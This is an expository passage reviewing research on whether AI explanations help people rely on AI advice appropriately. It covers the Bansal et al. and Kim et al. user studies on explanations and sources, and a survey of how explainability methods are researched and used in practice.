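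Suppose the officer alone is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, and that their errors are independent. Both are right in 63% of cases, only the AI in 27% and only the officer in 7%. If she accepts the AI's advice in a fraction $p$ of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, her accuracy is $63 + 27p + 7(1 - p) = 70 + 20p$ per cent. An explanation that raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 raises her accuracy from 80% to 84%, even if it doesn't help her recognise when the AI is wrong. Always accepting the advice would raise it to 90%.

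If the AI is also right only 70% of the time, the officer alone is right in 21% of cases and the AI alone in another 21%. Her overall accuracy is then 70% whatever the value of $p$. To do better, she has to accept good advice more often than bad advice. If she could always tell good advice from bad, she would be right 91% of the time.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this harder case on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the team. In those studies, explanations could have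 helped simply by persuading people to follow the AI more often.

### Answers from language models

A language model usually gives reasons for its answer without being asked. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these reasons affect people's trust in right and wrong answers. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, all with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. With each question, participants saw a response from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses with ChatGPT in 2024. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants didn't know this. Each response included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

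| Included with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers.)

When the AI gave answers without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, much as Bansal and colleagues had found for other kinds of AI. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

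The best combination depends on how often the model is right. At the rates in the table, adding an explanation to the sources would improve people's overall accuracy if the model were right more than about 57% of the time. Most developers would therefore probably include both. But when Theta was wrong, adding the explanation lowered people's accuracy from 31.8% to 23.1%, so they missed more of its errors. The threshold may well differ for less misleading questions.

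Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. Some of that difference may be because more careful people click more. The links were real and relevant, which is not always true of the sources a language model gives.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned which explanations would contain a contradiction, and with only three cases, the difference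 may partly reflect the questions. They suggest that software could highlight such contradictions. If newer models contradict themselves less often, users will also have fewer signs that an answer is wrong.

Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine of them took at least some of its responses as fairly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, for example because it listed the steps of a calculation. Three people who knew a lot about language models rejected this idea. The experiment didn't depend on who was right, because it measured whether explanations helped people judge the answers, and an explanation can do that without describing how the model works.

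### What researchers test and what practitioners use

Few researchers run studies like these. In a position paper for ICML 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined their goal, and 11% included a user study. By contrast, 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful, and 76% claimed to demonstrate a practical benefit, such as finding errors in a model.

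The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. They checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. That many errors wouldn't change the conclusion that most papers propose methods, but they could make either of the 11% figures much too high or too low.

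Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of these, 70.6% used attribution, which was the main subject of only 18% of the papers. They more often chose a method because it was easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%). When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either not checked whether their explanations were correct or assumed so because the explanations looked as expected.

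Even so, about three quarters of respondents found the explanations at least moderately helpful. The researchers warn that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that data scientists can be enthusiastic about tools they misuse, as Kaur and colleagues found. The sample is also small, and 70.6% of it came from universities, so it provides little evidence about lenders or hospitals.

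The paper concludes that researchers should put less effort into new methods and more into stating what an explanation is for, who will use it and how to test it. It recommends checking automatic measures against people's performance on a real task. For example, researchers could test whether heatmaps with better deletion scores help people find more faults.

Researchers can choose the task by asking users what they would do with an explanation. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI systems for choosing drug doses and placing students in courses. They identified 60 actions that depended on 12 kinds of information. Some involved the system itself, but others included phoning a pharmacist or talking to another teacher. A developer could use the list to state which action an explanation should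 support and check whether people take it. The interviews show what people expect to do, which may differ from what they do at work.

Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss three objections to their proposal. One is that many current methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them before trying to build foundations. They answer that foundations also include goals and tests for future methods. Another objection is that quick, informal work helps practitioners sooner. They agree but consider this approach shortsighted, because shared principles could prevent years of wasted effort.

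The third objection is that theory can come later, as it did in deep learning. They reply that predictive accuracy gave deep learning a clear measure of progress, and that explainability has none. This seems right for the field as a whole, since a method can do well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another. But researchers can still measure whether explanations help with a single task. Kim and colleagues didn't need to settle what counts as an explanation to find that sources helped people reject wrong answers.
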